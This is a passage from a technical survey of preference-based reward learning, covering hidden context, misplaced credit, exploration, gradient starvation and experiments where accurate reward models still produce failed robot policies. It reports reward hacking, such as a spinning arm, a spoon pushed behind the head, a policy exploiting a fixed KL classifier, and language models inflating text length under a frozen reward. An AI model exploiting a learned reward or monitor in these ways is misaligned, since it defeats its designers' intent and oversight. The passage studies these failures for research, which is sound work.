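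The two groups are partly answering different questions. Silver and colleagues explicitly separate their hypothesis about intelligence from the claim that rewards can represent every goal. The three-policy example counts against weighted sums but not against single numbers in general, because min(p, c) is a single number. For reward learning, the narrower question is whether any reward the learner can fit matches the person's choices. A program that adds up step rewards without keeping running totals cannot fit min(p, c), whichever side is right about intelligence.

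### Weights that change with the situation or the annotator

People also weigh objectives differently in different situations. The person in the corridor may care about clearance when it is crowded but not when it is nearly empty. A reward model that gets the number of people as input can learn a different weight for each situation, but a model without that input can only learn one compromise weight.

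Suppose the weight on clearance is 4 in a crowded corridor and 0 in a nearly empty one. Half the comparisons come from each corridor, and the two trajectories in every pair differ only by 1 unit of clearance. The person picks the trajectory with more clearance 98 percent of the time in the crowded corridor and 50 percent of the time in the nearly empty one, which averages to 74 percent. The single weight that predicts 74 percent is about 1.05, well below the average weight of 2. The fitted weight is lower because choice probabilities cannot exceed 100 percent, so strong preferences raise the overall percentage less than their weights would suggest.

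Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects the answers but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the size of the crowd or the identity of the annotator. They assume unlimited comparisons of every pair, answers that contain no errors once the hidden context is fixed, and a model that can give each option any score. They prove that standard fitting then ranks the options by Borda count, a rule from voting theory that scores each option by its average probability of winning against the others.

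The reward learned from pooled comparisons can rank options differently from their average value. Suppose 60 percent of annotators are in a hurry and value X 3 points more than Y, while the other 40 percent are frail and value Y 10 points more than X. Y is worth 2.2 points more on average. But each answer counts as one vote however strongly the annotator feels, so X wins 60 percent of the comparisons and gets the higher reward.

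How the fitted reward ranks X and Y also depends on which other trajectories the annotators compare. If they also compare a trajectory Z, which hurried annotators rank last and frail ones rank between Y and X, then X beats each of the others 60 percent of the time. Y beats X 40 percent of the time and always beats Z, so it wins 70 percent on average. The fitted reward now ranks Y above X, even though the annotators' preferences between X and Y haven't changed.

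The fitted ranking matches the ranking by average value if the hidden context only adds independent noise to each option, drawn from the same reasonably ordinary distribution. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method based on comparisons alone can recover that ranking in every case.

They also tested the effect of mixing objectives in a set of chatbot conversations. Annotators had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, but the reward model's training data did not show which criterion they had used. The researchers then checked how often each reward model scored a harmful reply above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. The model trained only on helpfulness did so for 52.4 percent of the prompts, the one trained only on harmlessness for 3.7 percent, and the one trained on both for 25.1 percent.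 The harmlessness model's accuracy at judging helpfulness was about chance, at 49.5 percent, compared with 68.2 percent for the combined model.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose reward models that output a range of possible scores for each reply. In one version, the text accounted for 89 percent of the variation in scores when the model was trained on helpfulness labels and 77 percent with harmlessness labels, but only 53 percent with both, which is a sign of hidden context. When each reply was judged by the low end of its range, the rate at which the models preferred harmful replies fell to 20.3 percent in this version and 13.4 percent in another. The experiment measured which replies the models preferred, not which features of the text they relied on, so it is evidence of conflicting labels rather than causal confusion.

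### How a poor fit gives credit to the wrong feature

A misspecified model leaves some of the person's choices unexplained, and training will use any feature that helps to predict them. Suppose the robot with two actions has a lamp that flashes whenever it switches actions. The person ignores the lamp, but the reward model receives it as an input. If the model assigns a reward of 2 to each flash and nothing to a or b, then aaaa and bbbb get 0 and aabb gets 2, which are exactly the person's values. If the robot can also flash the lamp while standing still, the best policy under this reward is to flash it at all four steps, which gets a learned reward of 8 but is worth nothing to the person.

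The lamp doesn't have to match the person's values this closely to get credit. For a comparison between trajectories A and B, let y be 1 if the person picks A and 0 otherwise, let q be the model's predicted probability of A, and let d be the number of flashes in A minus the number in B. If the weight on flashes starts at zero, the slope of the average loss with respect to that weight is

−average of (y − q)·d.

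If the model predicts the correct probabilities without the lamp, this average approaches zero as the data grow, and training gives the lamp almost no weight. In a misspecified model, the errors y − q follow a pattern, and training gives some weight to any feature that correlates with it. As with the missing progress score, more comparisons of the same kind don't remove that weight.

Giving the reward model the running totals lets it represent the correct reward, but a reward based on the lamp still fits the three trajectories equally well. To tell the two apart, the designer would also need a trajectory such as abab, which is worth 2 to the person but contains three flashes, so the lamp reward would give it 6.

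Hidden context can have a similar effect. Suppose the person cares most about clearance when the corridor is crowded. The corridor is crowded in the mornings, when sunlight falls on the floor, but the reward model's input does not include the number of people. If the model is a neural network, it can learn to give clearance a high weight in sunlight and a low weight otherwise. This improves its predictions for new comparisons from the same corridor, because sunlight is correlated with crowding. If the corridor is crowded one evening, however, the model gives clearance too little weight.

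## Why can training then settle on a poor policy?

When a robot still behaves badly after long training, papers often say that it is stuck in a local optimum. Strictly, a local optimum is a policy that no small change improves, although a better policy exists. Papers that describe training as minimising a loss call it a local minimum.

Researchers also use these phrases loosely for problems that need different remedies. The learned reward may be highest for the wrong policy, so even a perfect search would end there. New comparisons may come only from the current policy, so nobody judges the behaviour that would expose an error. Or the reward model may learn the easiest feature in the comparisons and then almost stop learning.

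### Five detours

Suppose the corridor robot's policy has a single setting, the width of its detour around people. The people stand in groups, so a narrow detour reduces the robot's progress without getting it clear of anyone.

| Detour width | Progress | Clearance | True total, p + 2c | Total with learned weights (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
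| 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

Width 4 is best for the person. A search that starts at width 0 and changes the width one step at a time will not find it, even with the true reward, because width 1 is worth less than width 0. This makes width 0 a local optimum in the strict sense. A search that started at width 2 and always moved to the better neighbour would reach width 4.

The last column uses the weights (3, 0), which fitted the early comparisons perfectly because progress and clearance rose together in them. Width 0 scores highest of the five widths under this reward, so a more thorough search would only make the robot more likely to choose it.

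Now suppose the robot mostly takes width 0, with small random variations, and the person compares only widths 0, 1 and 2. Clearance is zero in all of them, so its weight doesn't affect the predictions and the comparisons cannot correct it. They do correct the weight on progress, which falls from 3 to 1. The learned totals become 5, 4, 3, 3 and 3, and width 0 still has the highest. The robot keeps producing the same kind of trajectory, so the next comparisons cannot correct the clearance weight either.

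One comparison between widths 0 and 4 could expose the error. The person would pick width 4 about 98 percent of the time, but the weights (1, 0) predict 12 percent.

The early comparisons also matter, because they fixed the sum of the two weights at 3. If the program keeps them, a weight of 1 on progress leaves 2 for clearance, which is correct. The error persists only if the program refits the reward to recent comparisons alone or never had earlier comparisons that varied clearance.

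### Is the reward or the search at fault?

To tell whether a poor policy comes from a wrong reward or a failed search, one can score it and a known good policy with the learned reward. If the poor policy scores higher, the reward is wrong and a better search will not help. If the good policy scores higher, the search failed to find a policy that scores better under the learned reward.

In the detour example, the weights (3, 0) give width 0 a score of 15 and width 4 a score of 9, so the reward itself favors the wrong width. With the true weights the scores are 5 and 9, so if the robot still gets stuck at width 0, the training has failed to find the width that scores higher.

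Passing the test doesn't make a reward correct. The weights (1.5, 1.5) undervalue clearance, but they still give width 4 a score of 9 and width 0 a score of 7.5. A third policy could also score higher than both while being worse than either, and a better search would then do harm. The test also requires a good policy to compare against. Researchers can train one on the true reward in a simulation, but elsewhere they might need a human demonstration.

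Tien and colleagues applied this test to simulated robots. They found that the reward was usually the problem, but in one set of runs with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the search had failed. Both problems therefore occur in preference-based learning.

In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), a reward for text learned from examples of human behaviour instead of preferences failed in a similar way. When the researchers froze the reward and trained a language model on it, the model's texts came to score higher than the human ones, and their average length grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (words or pieces of words). When the researchers kept updating the reward during training, the average grew only from 553 to 648. The paper limits its claim to these runs and does not claim that updating prevents every such failure.

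If the reward is at fault, the test does not show why. The data may lack comparisons that vary clearance separately, or the reward model may have learned little from the ones that do. An engineer has to look at the comparisons to tell which.

### Searches that stall and searches that are slow

Zeng (2025) found signs of a stalled search in a setting without a learned reward, in *Learning a Policy from User Preferences*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. A simulated user guides a search over many policies. The environment reports a separate score for each of two objectives, so the program never has to guess which objective decided a choice. After each round, the user picks a favourite policy, and the program continues training only the policies that match or beat it on both objectives, allowing for slightly lower scores.

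This rule could trap the corridor robot. A user who sees only widths 0, 1 and 2 would pick width 0. With a narrow margin, the program would then drop width 2 because it loses too much progress, although small steps lead from width 2 to width 4.

Zeng tested the method on a car that has to climb a hill and on HalfCheetah. For each task, the thesis set three pairs of target scores and ran each search five times, with a limit of 5 million steps for the car and 7.5 million for HalfCheetah. The simulated user always picked the policy closest to the target. These are the numbers of runs that failed to reach it in time:

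| Task and target | Search restricted by the user's choices | Unrestricted search |
|---|---|---|
| Car, balanced | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Car, mainly speed | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Car, mainly low fuel use | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| HalfCheetah, balanced | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| HalfCheetah, mainly speed | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| HalfCheetah, mainly low effort | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Zeng believes the restricted search failed on HalfCheetah because it got stuck in local optima, since the simulated user kept picking the same policy for several rounds without any improvement. This is plausible, but the restriction itself may have excluded useful policies. In a separate experiment, one run ended up with no policies at all, probably because none satisfied the limits. Zeng suggests loosening the limits when progress stalls, which would also help to show whether they were the problem. The limits are not harmful in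 general, since the restricted search failed in 6 of the 30 runs and the unrestricted one in 12.

A search can also stall when neighboring options score the same. The weights (3, 0) give widths 2, 3 and 4 the same score, so a robot at width 3 has no reason to move either way. The same problem arises in training language models when an algorithm compares several attempts at one problem and every attempt fails. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes a remedy, but 200 training steps with it did not improve the weakest model tested, which almost never solved most of the problems. In earlier work, "gradient starvation" refers to a different problem, in which one feature slows the learning of another.

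Training can look stuck on a poor policy when it is only slow. When a training method adds up several objectives with fixed weights, the easier objectives may improve first while the harder ones lag. In *MGDA-DECOUPLED*, Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026) give this as a reason to adjust the weights during training, citing earlier work for the claim that fixed weights neglect harder objectives. Each objective in their setting has its own preference labels, so the problem is not misplaced credit in a learned reward.

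The paper's small test problem has two adjustable numbers and two losses, both of which are zero at the point (0, 1). The first loss rises gently in every direction from there, while the second forms a steep valley along a circle of radius 1. At the starting point both losses are a little above 2, but the second is about eight times as steep. With equal weights, training therefore moves to the circle first and then slowly along it. It gets close to the solution after 1,201 steps, compared with 265 for the proposed method. Equal weights only delayed the solution, but someone who stopped after 300 steps might have concluded that they prevented training from reaching it.

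The proposed method, MGDA-Decoupled, divides each loss's gradient by the loss. It then chooses non-negative weights that add up to 1 and make the weighted sum of these scaled gradients as short as possible. This gives a larger weight to a loss that is still large but has a gentle slope, since it is probably far from its minimum. At the starting point, the weights are about 0.91 for the first loss and 0.09 for the second. The method applies these weights to the original gradients.

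An older method, MGDA, leaves out the division and gets stuck. It chooses the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible. On the circle, the gradient of the second loss vanishes, so MGDA gives that loss nearly all the weight and training almost stops, even though moving along the circle would still reduce the first loss. The rule for choosing the weights causes the stall, since an equally weighted sum of the losses has no local minimum at that point.

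Vári-Kakas and colleagues also trained two small language models on UltraFeedback, a collection of rated replies, with separate preferences for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. Another language model compared the trained models' replies with the best reply in the collection. On each objective, the win rate minus the loss rate was higher with MGDA-Decoupled than with equal weights, by 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points for one model and 0.3 to 1.4 points for the other. They tested whether the models improved significantly over the starting models, but not whether MGDA-Decoupled was significantly better than equal weights. The four objectives also overlap considerably, so they may rarely have conflicted. These small differences are weak evidence that equal weights had neglected a hard objective.

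### Comparisons that follow the policy

In the detour example, the person never saw width 4 because the robot never tried it. Theorists call it passive exploration when the program relies on the policy's own randomness to produce something new. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) points out that passive exploration may never reach the best action if the policy gives it a small probability. If the robot took the widest detour once in 10,000 trajectories, a batch of 1,000 trajectories would have less than a 10 percent chance of containing one. The program would still have to select that trajectory for a comparison.

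Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. A parameter β sets how strongly training holds the model near its starting policy. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) proves that, unless the starting policy already covers good behaviour, the number of comparisons that Online DPO needs can grow exponentially with 1/β. If it grew as e^(1/β), for example, halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 would raise it from about 22,000 to 485 million. This is a worst case, and not every task will come close to it.

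Comparisons from the current policy can also help. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that policies from the middle of training often cover the best policy's behaviour much better than the original data do, but it calls for deliberate exploration when the original data lack variety. The corridor robot could get a useful comparison by chance, without deliberate exploration. Widths 2 and 3 differ only in clearance, so comparing them would raise the weight on clearance and make width 4 more attractive.

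One way to explore deliberately is to be optimistic. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025), the program scores each possible reward by how well it fits the comparisons, plus a bonus for how much the best policy could earn under it. Suppose the comparisons have fixed the weight on progress at 1, but the weight on clearance could be anything from 0 to 3. The optimistic choice is 3, which gives width 4 a total of 12. The robot tries that width, and the person's answers can then correct the weight.

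Zhu and colleagues recommend pessimism, which would instead set the weight to 0 and keep the robot at width 0. This is sensible when nobody can answer further questions, but it would preserve this error when somebody can. Optimism is also risky, because a robot that tries uncertain behaviour in a real corridor may hurt someone.

An experiment by Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, seems at first to contradict the case for wider comparisons. They noticed that common methods often collect preferences on clips that the current policy is unlikely to produce any more. Their own method uses only clips from the most recent trajectories. With the same number of simulated answers, it outperformed two established methods on six movement tasks and also did well on three tasks with a robot arm. When they instead drew 20 or 50 percent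 of the questions from the entire store of past behaviour, the policies got worse on movement tasks.

But stored clips show only what the robot has already done. If it has never gone beyond width 2, none of them vary clearance either, and questions about them use up answers that could have improved the current policy. Hu and colleagues measured how well the policies performed with a limited number of answers, not which features the reward relied on. Their result is evidence against choosing old clips at random, but it has little bearing on optimistic exploration.

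Tien and colleagues tested whether fresh comparisons would correct a reward that was already wrong. They first trained a reward and a policy on a fixed set of trajectories, some from an expert. Then, in each of 50 rounds, they took 10 trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the original trajectories, and trained both the reward and the policy further. The reward predicted test comparisons well throughout, but the policy still performed poorly. A lack of good trajectories cannot fully explain this, since the comparisons included some.

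Passive exploration can provably hide a better policy, but these experiments don't isolate it as a cause of confusion between objectives. A researcher could do so by training two robots in the same way, with the same number of answers, and varying the neglected objective in the comparisons for only one of them.

### When the easiest feature explains enough

The reward model may learn little about some objectives even from comparisons that vary all of them. As in the lamp example, each comparison changes the weights in proportion to the model's error. That error is 0.5 if the model rates the two trajectories equally, but only 0.01 once it gives the person's answer a probability of 0.99. If progress alone predicts most answers this well, those comparisons barely raise the weight on clearance.

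*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and described how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Under the more general definition in *Gradient Starvation* (2020), one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second.

Suppose that in the corridor the person always prefers the trajectory that is ahead on both objectives, and that its lead on clearance is always 1. Training adds a small penalty for large weights, 0.005 times the sum of their squares, to the average loss. If the preferred trajectory also leads by 1 on progress, both weights end at about 1.96. If it leads by 5 on progress, the weight on progress ends at about 1.17 and the weight on clearance at only 0.23. Clearance still predicts the answers perfectly, but the model can now predict them with a smaller penalty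 by relying mostly on progress.

The penalised loss has only one minimum and training reaches it, so training is not stuck in a local minimum. Restarting with different weights would lead to the same reward.

*Gradient Starvation* proves that the effect occurs under the simplifying assumptions of two classes, two weakly linked features, and a network so wide that it behaves almost like a linear model. Preference reward models use the same two-class cross-entropy loss, so the argument plausibly applies to them. But starvation need not last. If the person's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model and the objectives vary independently, some answers will go against progress and keep producing errors. With enough such answers, a linear reward model without a penalty on its weights recovers the true weights.

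The paper's experiments use image classifiers. In one, a network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. The digit's colour matched the correct answer in 80 to 90 percent of the training images but only 10 percent of the test images. An ordinary network got 23.7 percent of the test images right, while a network trained on grey images got 73.0 percent. Spectral decoupling, a remedy that penalises large outputs instead of large weights, reached 68.4 percent. This network also learned the colour but relied on it less confidently, so the digit's shape could outweigh it. The researchers tuned all the methods with access to the test conditions, which they admit is unrealistic.

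In another experiment, a network classified people in photographs as having blond or dark hair. Blond men made up 0.85 percent of the training photographs. The ordinary network's accuracy was 94.6 percent on average but only 40.4 percent for its worst group, the blond men. A version of spectral decoupling raised accuracy for the worst group to 83.2 percent but lowered the average to 91.6 percent.

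The nearest evidence for reward models comes from *A Long Way to Go* (2023), which tracked how reward models for text scored each training comparison over time. In most of the comparisons that were easy for the models, the preferred reply was the longer one. When the models were confidently wrong, they had usually favored the longer reply. The paper infers that reward models probably have difficulty learning deeper features from preferences.

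That pattern fits gradient starvation, but the deeper features may be hard to learn even without an easy one present. Starvation is therefore still a proposed explanation for reward models. A direct test would fit the same model to two sets of comparisons that differ only in how much length varies, and check whether the other features get less credit when length varies more.

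## When did the confusion appear in controlled robot experiments?

Tien and colleagues looked for causal confusion in simulated robots, using preferences generated from known rewards. They presented the results in 2023 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in a paper that grew out of the workshop paper *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They describe the work as the first systematic study of causal confusion in learning rewards from preferences. Most of their experiments produced an accurate reward model but a bad policy. It is hard to tell whether mixing several objectives in one preference caused the bad policies.

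### Preferences from known rewards

The study has three main tasks. In Reacher, an arm with two joints has to bring its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoon of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches an itchy spot on the patient's arm. The true reward in each task adds up several objectives:

| Task | Terms of the true reward |
|---|---|
| Reacher | Fingertip close to the target; small torques at the joints |
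| Feeding | Spoon close to the mouth; small actions; food in the mouth and not on the floor; a score for the patient's preferences, which depends on food hitting the patient, how fast food enters the mouth, the spoon's movement and the force on the patient |
| Itch Scratching | Tool close to the itch; small actions; scratching motions; a similar score for the patient's preferences, which depends partly on force |

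For Reacher, the reward at each step is

r = −(distance from fingertip to target) − (size of the torques)².

A program adds up the true reward over each trajectory and labels the trajectory with the higher total as the preferred one. The reward model gets only this label, so it has the same problem as the learner in the corridor.

Tien and colleagues trained an expert policy on the true reward, then made it act at random with a probability of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent at each step to get trajectories of varying quality. They recorded 40, 120 or 324 trajectories and compared every pair, which gave 780, 7,140 or 52,326 comparisons. The test set has 1,770 comparisons between 60 other trajectories.

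Random actions probably worsen several objectives at once. A Reacher arm that moves at random misses the target and wastes torque. The paper doesn't report how strongly the reward terms were correlated, but data like these may resemble the corridor comparisons in which progress and clearance rose and fell together.

The reward model was a neural network with two hidden layers. In the main experiments it received all the features that determine the true reward, so missing information could not explain a failure. Distractors, such as joint angles, made up 8 of the 13 input numbers in Reacher, 21 of 40 in Feeding and 23 of 42 in Itch Scratching.

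The researchers then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, for 1 million steps each, and averaged the results over three random seeds. They looked for reward misidentification and scored both policies with the learned reward to check whether the policy search had failed.

### Accurate reward models, failed robots

With 52,326 comparisons, they found reward misidentification in all three tasks:

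| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy of the reward model | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success, policy trained on the learned reward | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |
| Success, policy trained on the true reward | 82.7% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Learned reward of the policy trained on it | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward of the policy trained on the true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

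In every task, the worse policy earned more of the learned reward, so a failed search was not the main problem.

More data helped in Feeding, where success rose from 5.7 percent with the smallest data set to 43.7 percent with the middle one and 60.3 percent with the largest. Success in Itch Scratching never rose above 1.3 percent. In Reacher, success rose from 4.0 to 10.0 percent, but the average true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7. The policy trained on the true reward averaged −5.6. There were only three seeds, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

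Many of the test pairs were probably easy, which makes the test accuracies less impressive. If the six levels of randomness were equally common, about 85 percent of the pairs compared trajectories from different levels. A model can get most of those right by detecting almost any sign of random movement.

### Spinning, overshooting and flailing

In Reacher, the trained arm folded up and spun very fast. The reward model correctly ranked trajectories with a folded arm below ones that reached the target, but it gave a much higher reward to an arm that was folded and spinning.

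Tien and colleagues used saliency maps to find out why. They ran a trajectory from the trained policy through the reward network and calculated how much the reward at each step would change if each input rose slightly. They also recorded how widely each input varied, because an input with a small effect can still change the reward a lot if it becomes very large.

The arm's angular velocity, a distractor, was such an input, and the learned reward rose only slightly with it. Suppose, for illustration, that each unit of velocity adds 0.02 to the reward. A velocity of 5 would add 0.1 per step, which would rarely change the outcome of a comparison, but a velocity of 100 would add 2 per step, and a policy could get more reward by spinning than by reaching the target.

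The Reacher model was also wrong about the objectives themselves. It rewarded torque at the second joint at nearly every step, although the true reward penalises torque. It also rewarded a larger gap between fingertip and target in one direction. These features did determine the preferences, so removing distractors from the input would not directly correct the errors.

In Feeding, the robot moved the spoon into the patient's head and then behind it. If y is the spoon's position along a line through the mouth, with 0 at the mouth and negative values in front of the face, the true reward for closeness along this line is −|y|. As long as the spoon stays in front of the face, −|y| equals y, so a reward of y fits just as well. When the spoon is 5 units behind the mouth, the true reward is −5 and the learned one is +5. The successful trajectories all stayed in front of the face, so the comparisons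 contained little evidence to distinguish the two rewards.

This error can occur without a distractor or a second objective. The learner would have faced the same ambiguity if the person had cared only about the distance between spoon and mouth.

In Itch Scratching, the learned reward rose with two components of the robot's action. The robot kept the tool near the itch while turning the last section of its arm in circles. The true reward penalises large actions, so the model rewarded something that counted against the robot in the preferences. This may have happened because those movements accompanied successful scratching in the data, in which case the model attributed the effect of one objective to another. But the researchers didn't test this explanation.

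A misleading reward doesn't always produce a bad policy. The saliency method comes from *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), which fitted reward models directly to known rewards in small grid worlds and Atari games. In one grid world, adding a second goal block distorted the model's outputs, but a policy trained on them still did well. In another environment, the learned reward would have sent the agent to an object that destroys the goal, which earns nothing under the true reward. A saliency map can suggest what a reward model relies on, but finding out whether that affects the policy requires training one.

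### Distractors, wrong labels and larger networks

Tien and colleagues next changed one part of the setup at a time. In Reacher, removing all the distractors greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost linearly with the number they left in. This is good evidence that distractors caused much of the failure in that task. Removing them also slightly raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons, so the data contained some evidence against relying on them.

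The same change didn't appear to help in Feeding. The researchers explain that the main error there concerns the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which is a causal feature. Another possible reason is that the reward model lost information it needed. The researchers list the spoon's current position as a distractor, so they may have removed it, but their formula for the patient's preferences uses it together with the previous position.

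The labels in these experiments contained no mistakes. In a separate test, the researchers sampled each label from the Bradley-Terry model, which made 2.7 percent of the labels wrong in the middle data set and 2.9 percent in the largest. Policies trained on these labels were worse than those trained on perfect labels, and they got worse as the data set grew. Distractors and wrong labels together harmed the policies more than either did alone.

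Each pair of trajectories had only one label, which doesn't give the probability of choosing one over the other. With those probabilities, Bradley-Terry mistakes would in theory be useful, because they would show how far apart the two trajectories are in reward. Without them, a network can fit an individual wrong label by assigning reward to a feature that happened to accompany it.

The harm to the policies didn't show up in validation accuracy. Some reward models with 99.5 percent accuracy led to worse policies than models that were trained on less data and had 98.5 percent accuracy.

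The evidence on network size is mixed. The workshop abstract describes learned rewards as highly sensitive to increasing model capacity. In the fuller results, larger networks steadily improved Feeding when the data set was large. In Reacher, performance first rose with network size, then fell below that of the smallest network. On the smallest data sets, larger networks generally did worse and had lower validation accuracy. This looks like ordinary overfitting, which a standard test can detect.

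### When the reward model cannot see what mattered

In the main Feeding experiment, the researchers added inputs that track the food, which the simulator's default inputs leave out. When they went back to the default inputs, the trained policy performed much worse. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

A policy trained on the true reward learned to feed the patient even with these limited inputs, so the robot could act well without observing the food. The reward model, however, needed information about the food to account for the preferences.

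This is an omitted objective, like the missing progress score in the corridor, where the learner gave clearance a weight with the wrong sign. In Feeding, the saliency maps showed increased weights on one joint angle and two components of the action. The model also gave more weight to one component of the distance between spoon and mouth, but a model with food information in its inputs did something similar. The measured failure supports the general prediction that hidden objectives distort the visible ones, but it doesn't confirm any particular change of sign.

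The problem was different in Itch Scratching, where a movement counts as a scratch only if it touches the skin close enough to the itch, lands far enough from the previous contact point, and doesn't exceed a maximum force. The reward model received the current and previous positions and forces, so it had the information it needed to identify a scratch. It still failed with more data, larger networks, perfect labels or no distractors.

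The researchers then added an input called "scratched", which directly indicates whether the robot has just made a valid scratch, and performance improved dramatically. They suspect that relying on a few features that stay correlated with the labels throughout a trajectory was easier for the network to learn than a rule that combines several features. This resembles gradient starvation, but the experiment doesn't show whether starvation occurred or the rule was just hard to learn. In either case, the problem arose within a single objective, because recognising a scratch doesn't require weighing it against anything else.

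### Checks on a learned reward

A person has to interpret a saliency map. Tien and colleagues also used two numerical measures. The first, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), measures the distance between a learned reward and the true one. It ignores differences in scale and potential shaping, which don't change the best policy. A distance of zero means the two rewards have no other differences.

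EPIC depends on the transitions used for the comparison. The researchers calculated it once on data like those used to fit the reward model and once on the data that policies produced during training:

| Reward model | Distance on reward-fitting data | Distance on policy-training data |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Labels with mistakes | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
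| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Food visible | 0.165 | 0.309 |
| Food hidden | 0.684 | 0.699 |

On the reward-fitting data, the model trained on mistaken labels looked better than the one trained on perfect labels, and the larger network looked better than the smaller one. Both rankings reversed on the policy-training data. But when the food was hidden, the distance was already large on the reward-fitting data. Someone relying on the middle column would have caught that failure but chosen the wrong model in the other two cases.

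The other measure, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, shows how far the policy has moved from the data used to fit the reward. The researchers estimated it with a classifier trained to distinguish the policy's state-action pairs from those in the reward data. Hiding the food raised the divergence from 4.7 to 45.7. In Itch Scratching, leaving out the "scratched" input raised it from 8.6 to 15.6.

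These results fit the view that a confused reward leads the policy into unfamiliar states, where the reward model makes larger errors. But the pattern isn't consistent. Removing distractors in Feeding raised the divergence from 4.7 to 7.0, and mistaken labels in Reacher lowered it from 7.4 to 6.7 with the largest data set. A good policy can also differ from the mixture of expert and random behaviour in the data, so a high divergence doesn't prove there is a problem.

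EPIC also requires the true reward, which nobody has when the preferences come from real people. The KL divergence doesn't require the true reward, but it does require a trained policy, and at that point one could observe the robot's behavior directly.

### Penalising unfamiliar behaviour and asking again

In an appendix, Tien and colleagues tried penalising the policy for leaving the familiar data. They subtracted the estimated KL divergence, multiplied by 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10, from the learned reward. None of these settings helped, and performance got worse. The classifier that estimated the divergence had finished training before the policy started, and the researchers think the policy learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes as well as the reward model's.

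This is evidence against a fixed classifier more than against penalties in general. A classifier that keeps learning from the policy's new behaviour would be harder to exploit, but the experiment didn't include one.

The 50 rounds of fresh comparisons mentioned earlier, reported in another appendix, also left the policy performing poorly. In each round, the researchers trained the existing reward model, rather than a new one, for only 10 more passes over the data and the policy for 100 more iterations. The result shows that a confused reward can persist despite a good deal of correction, but comparisons collected from the beginning of training might work better.

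How the original trajectories were generated seems to have mattered less. In Reacher, trajectories from different stages of an expert's training worked no better than the usual mixture of expert and random actions.

### The exception: HalfCheetah

HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, gave a different result. The policy trained on the true reward succeeded 86.0 percent of the time. The policies trained on learned rewards did worse, for reasons that changed with the amount of data:

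| Comparisons | Learned reward of the policy trained on it | Learned reward of the policy trained on the true reward | Success, policy trained on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 1,608 | 1,101 | 39.7% |
| 7,140 | 684 | 676 | 64.7% |
| 52,326 | 191 | 816 | 33.0% |

With 780 comparisons, the learned reward was higher for the worse policy, as in the other tasks. With 7,140, it was about equal for the two policies. With 52,326, it was clearly higher for the better policy, so the remaining failure came from policy training, which had missed behaviour that would have earned four times as much of the learned reward.

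Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which they say essentially depends on one feature, the robot's forward speed. Their explanation alone does not show that only rewards with several objectives are unsafe.

But HalfCheetah's reward also has two terms. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* describes it as a weighted combination of forward speed and a penalty for large actions. Reacher's reward combines distance to the target with the same kind of penalty. The tasks differ in how much the smaller term matters and in the shape of the larger one. Speed is a single input that the network can pass straight through, whereas distance combines several inputs, and the direction that improves the reward changes on the other side of the target.

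*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* also found that a learned HalfCheetah reward can fail. The researchers trained a reward model and a policy together with 2,000 synthetic comparisons, then froze the reward model and used it to train new policies from scratch. The original policy trained for 1 million steps in some runs and up to 8 million in others, with the same number of comparisons. They did ten runs for each setting and trained five new policies on each learned reward.

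Longer training improved the original policies but made the new ones worse. In an 8-million-step example, nearly all the compared segments showed good running, while the segments from a 1-million-step run covered a much wider range. The researchers suggest that the reward model learned too little about how to get from poor to good running, which a new policy has to do first.

The task, the true reward and the number of comparisons were the same throughout, so HalfCheetah's simple reward cannot be enough to prevent failure. But the experiment doesn't establish that the reward models assigned reward to the wrong features. They may just have been unreliable in states that the comparisons rarely covered.

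A grid world in the same paper shows how that can happen. The agent earns reward by staying in one of two rooms, so the original policy rarely visits the second. Some reward models gave very high rewards to states in that second room, and new policies went there. Averaging the outputs of five reward models prevented these failures, probably because the five models rarely gave too high a reward to the same state. In another small grid world, training the original policy for longer did not harm new policies to a comparable degree.

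*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repeated this kind of test with rewards corrected using human feedback. New policies trained on the corrected rewards came close to the best possible performance in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But a reward that passes this test can still fail under longer training. In glucose monitoring, performance worsened when training continued for many more steps than the researchers had used while correcting the reward.

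### Lunar Lander

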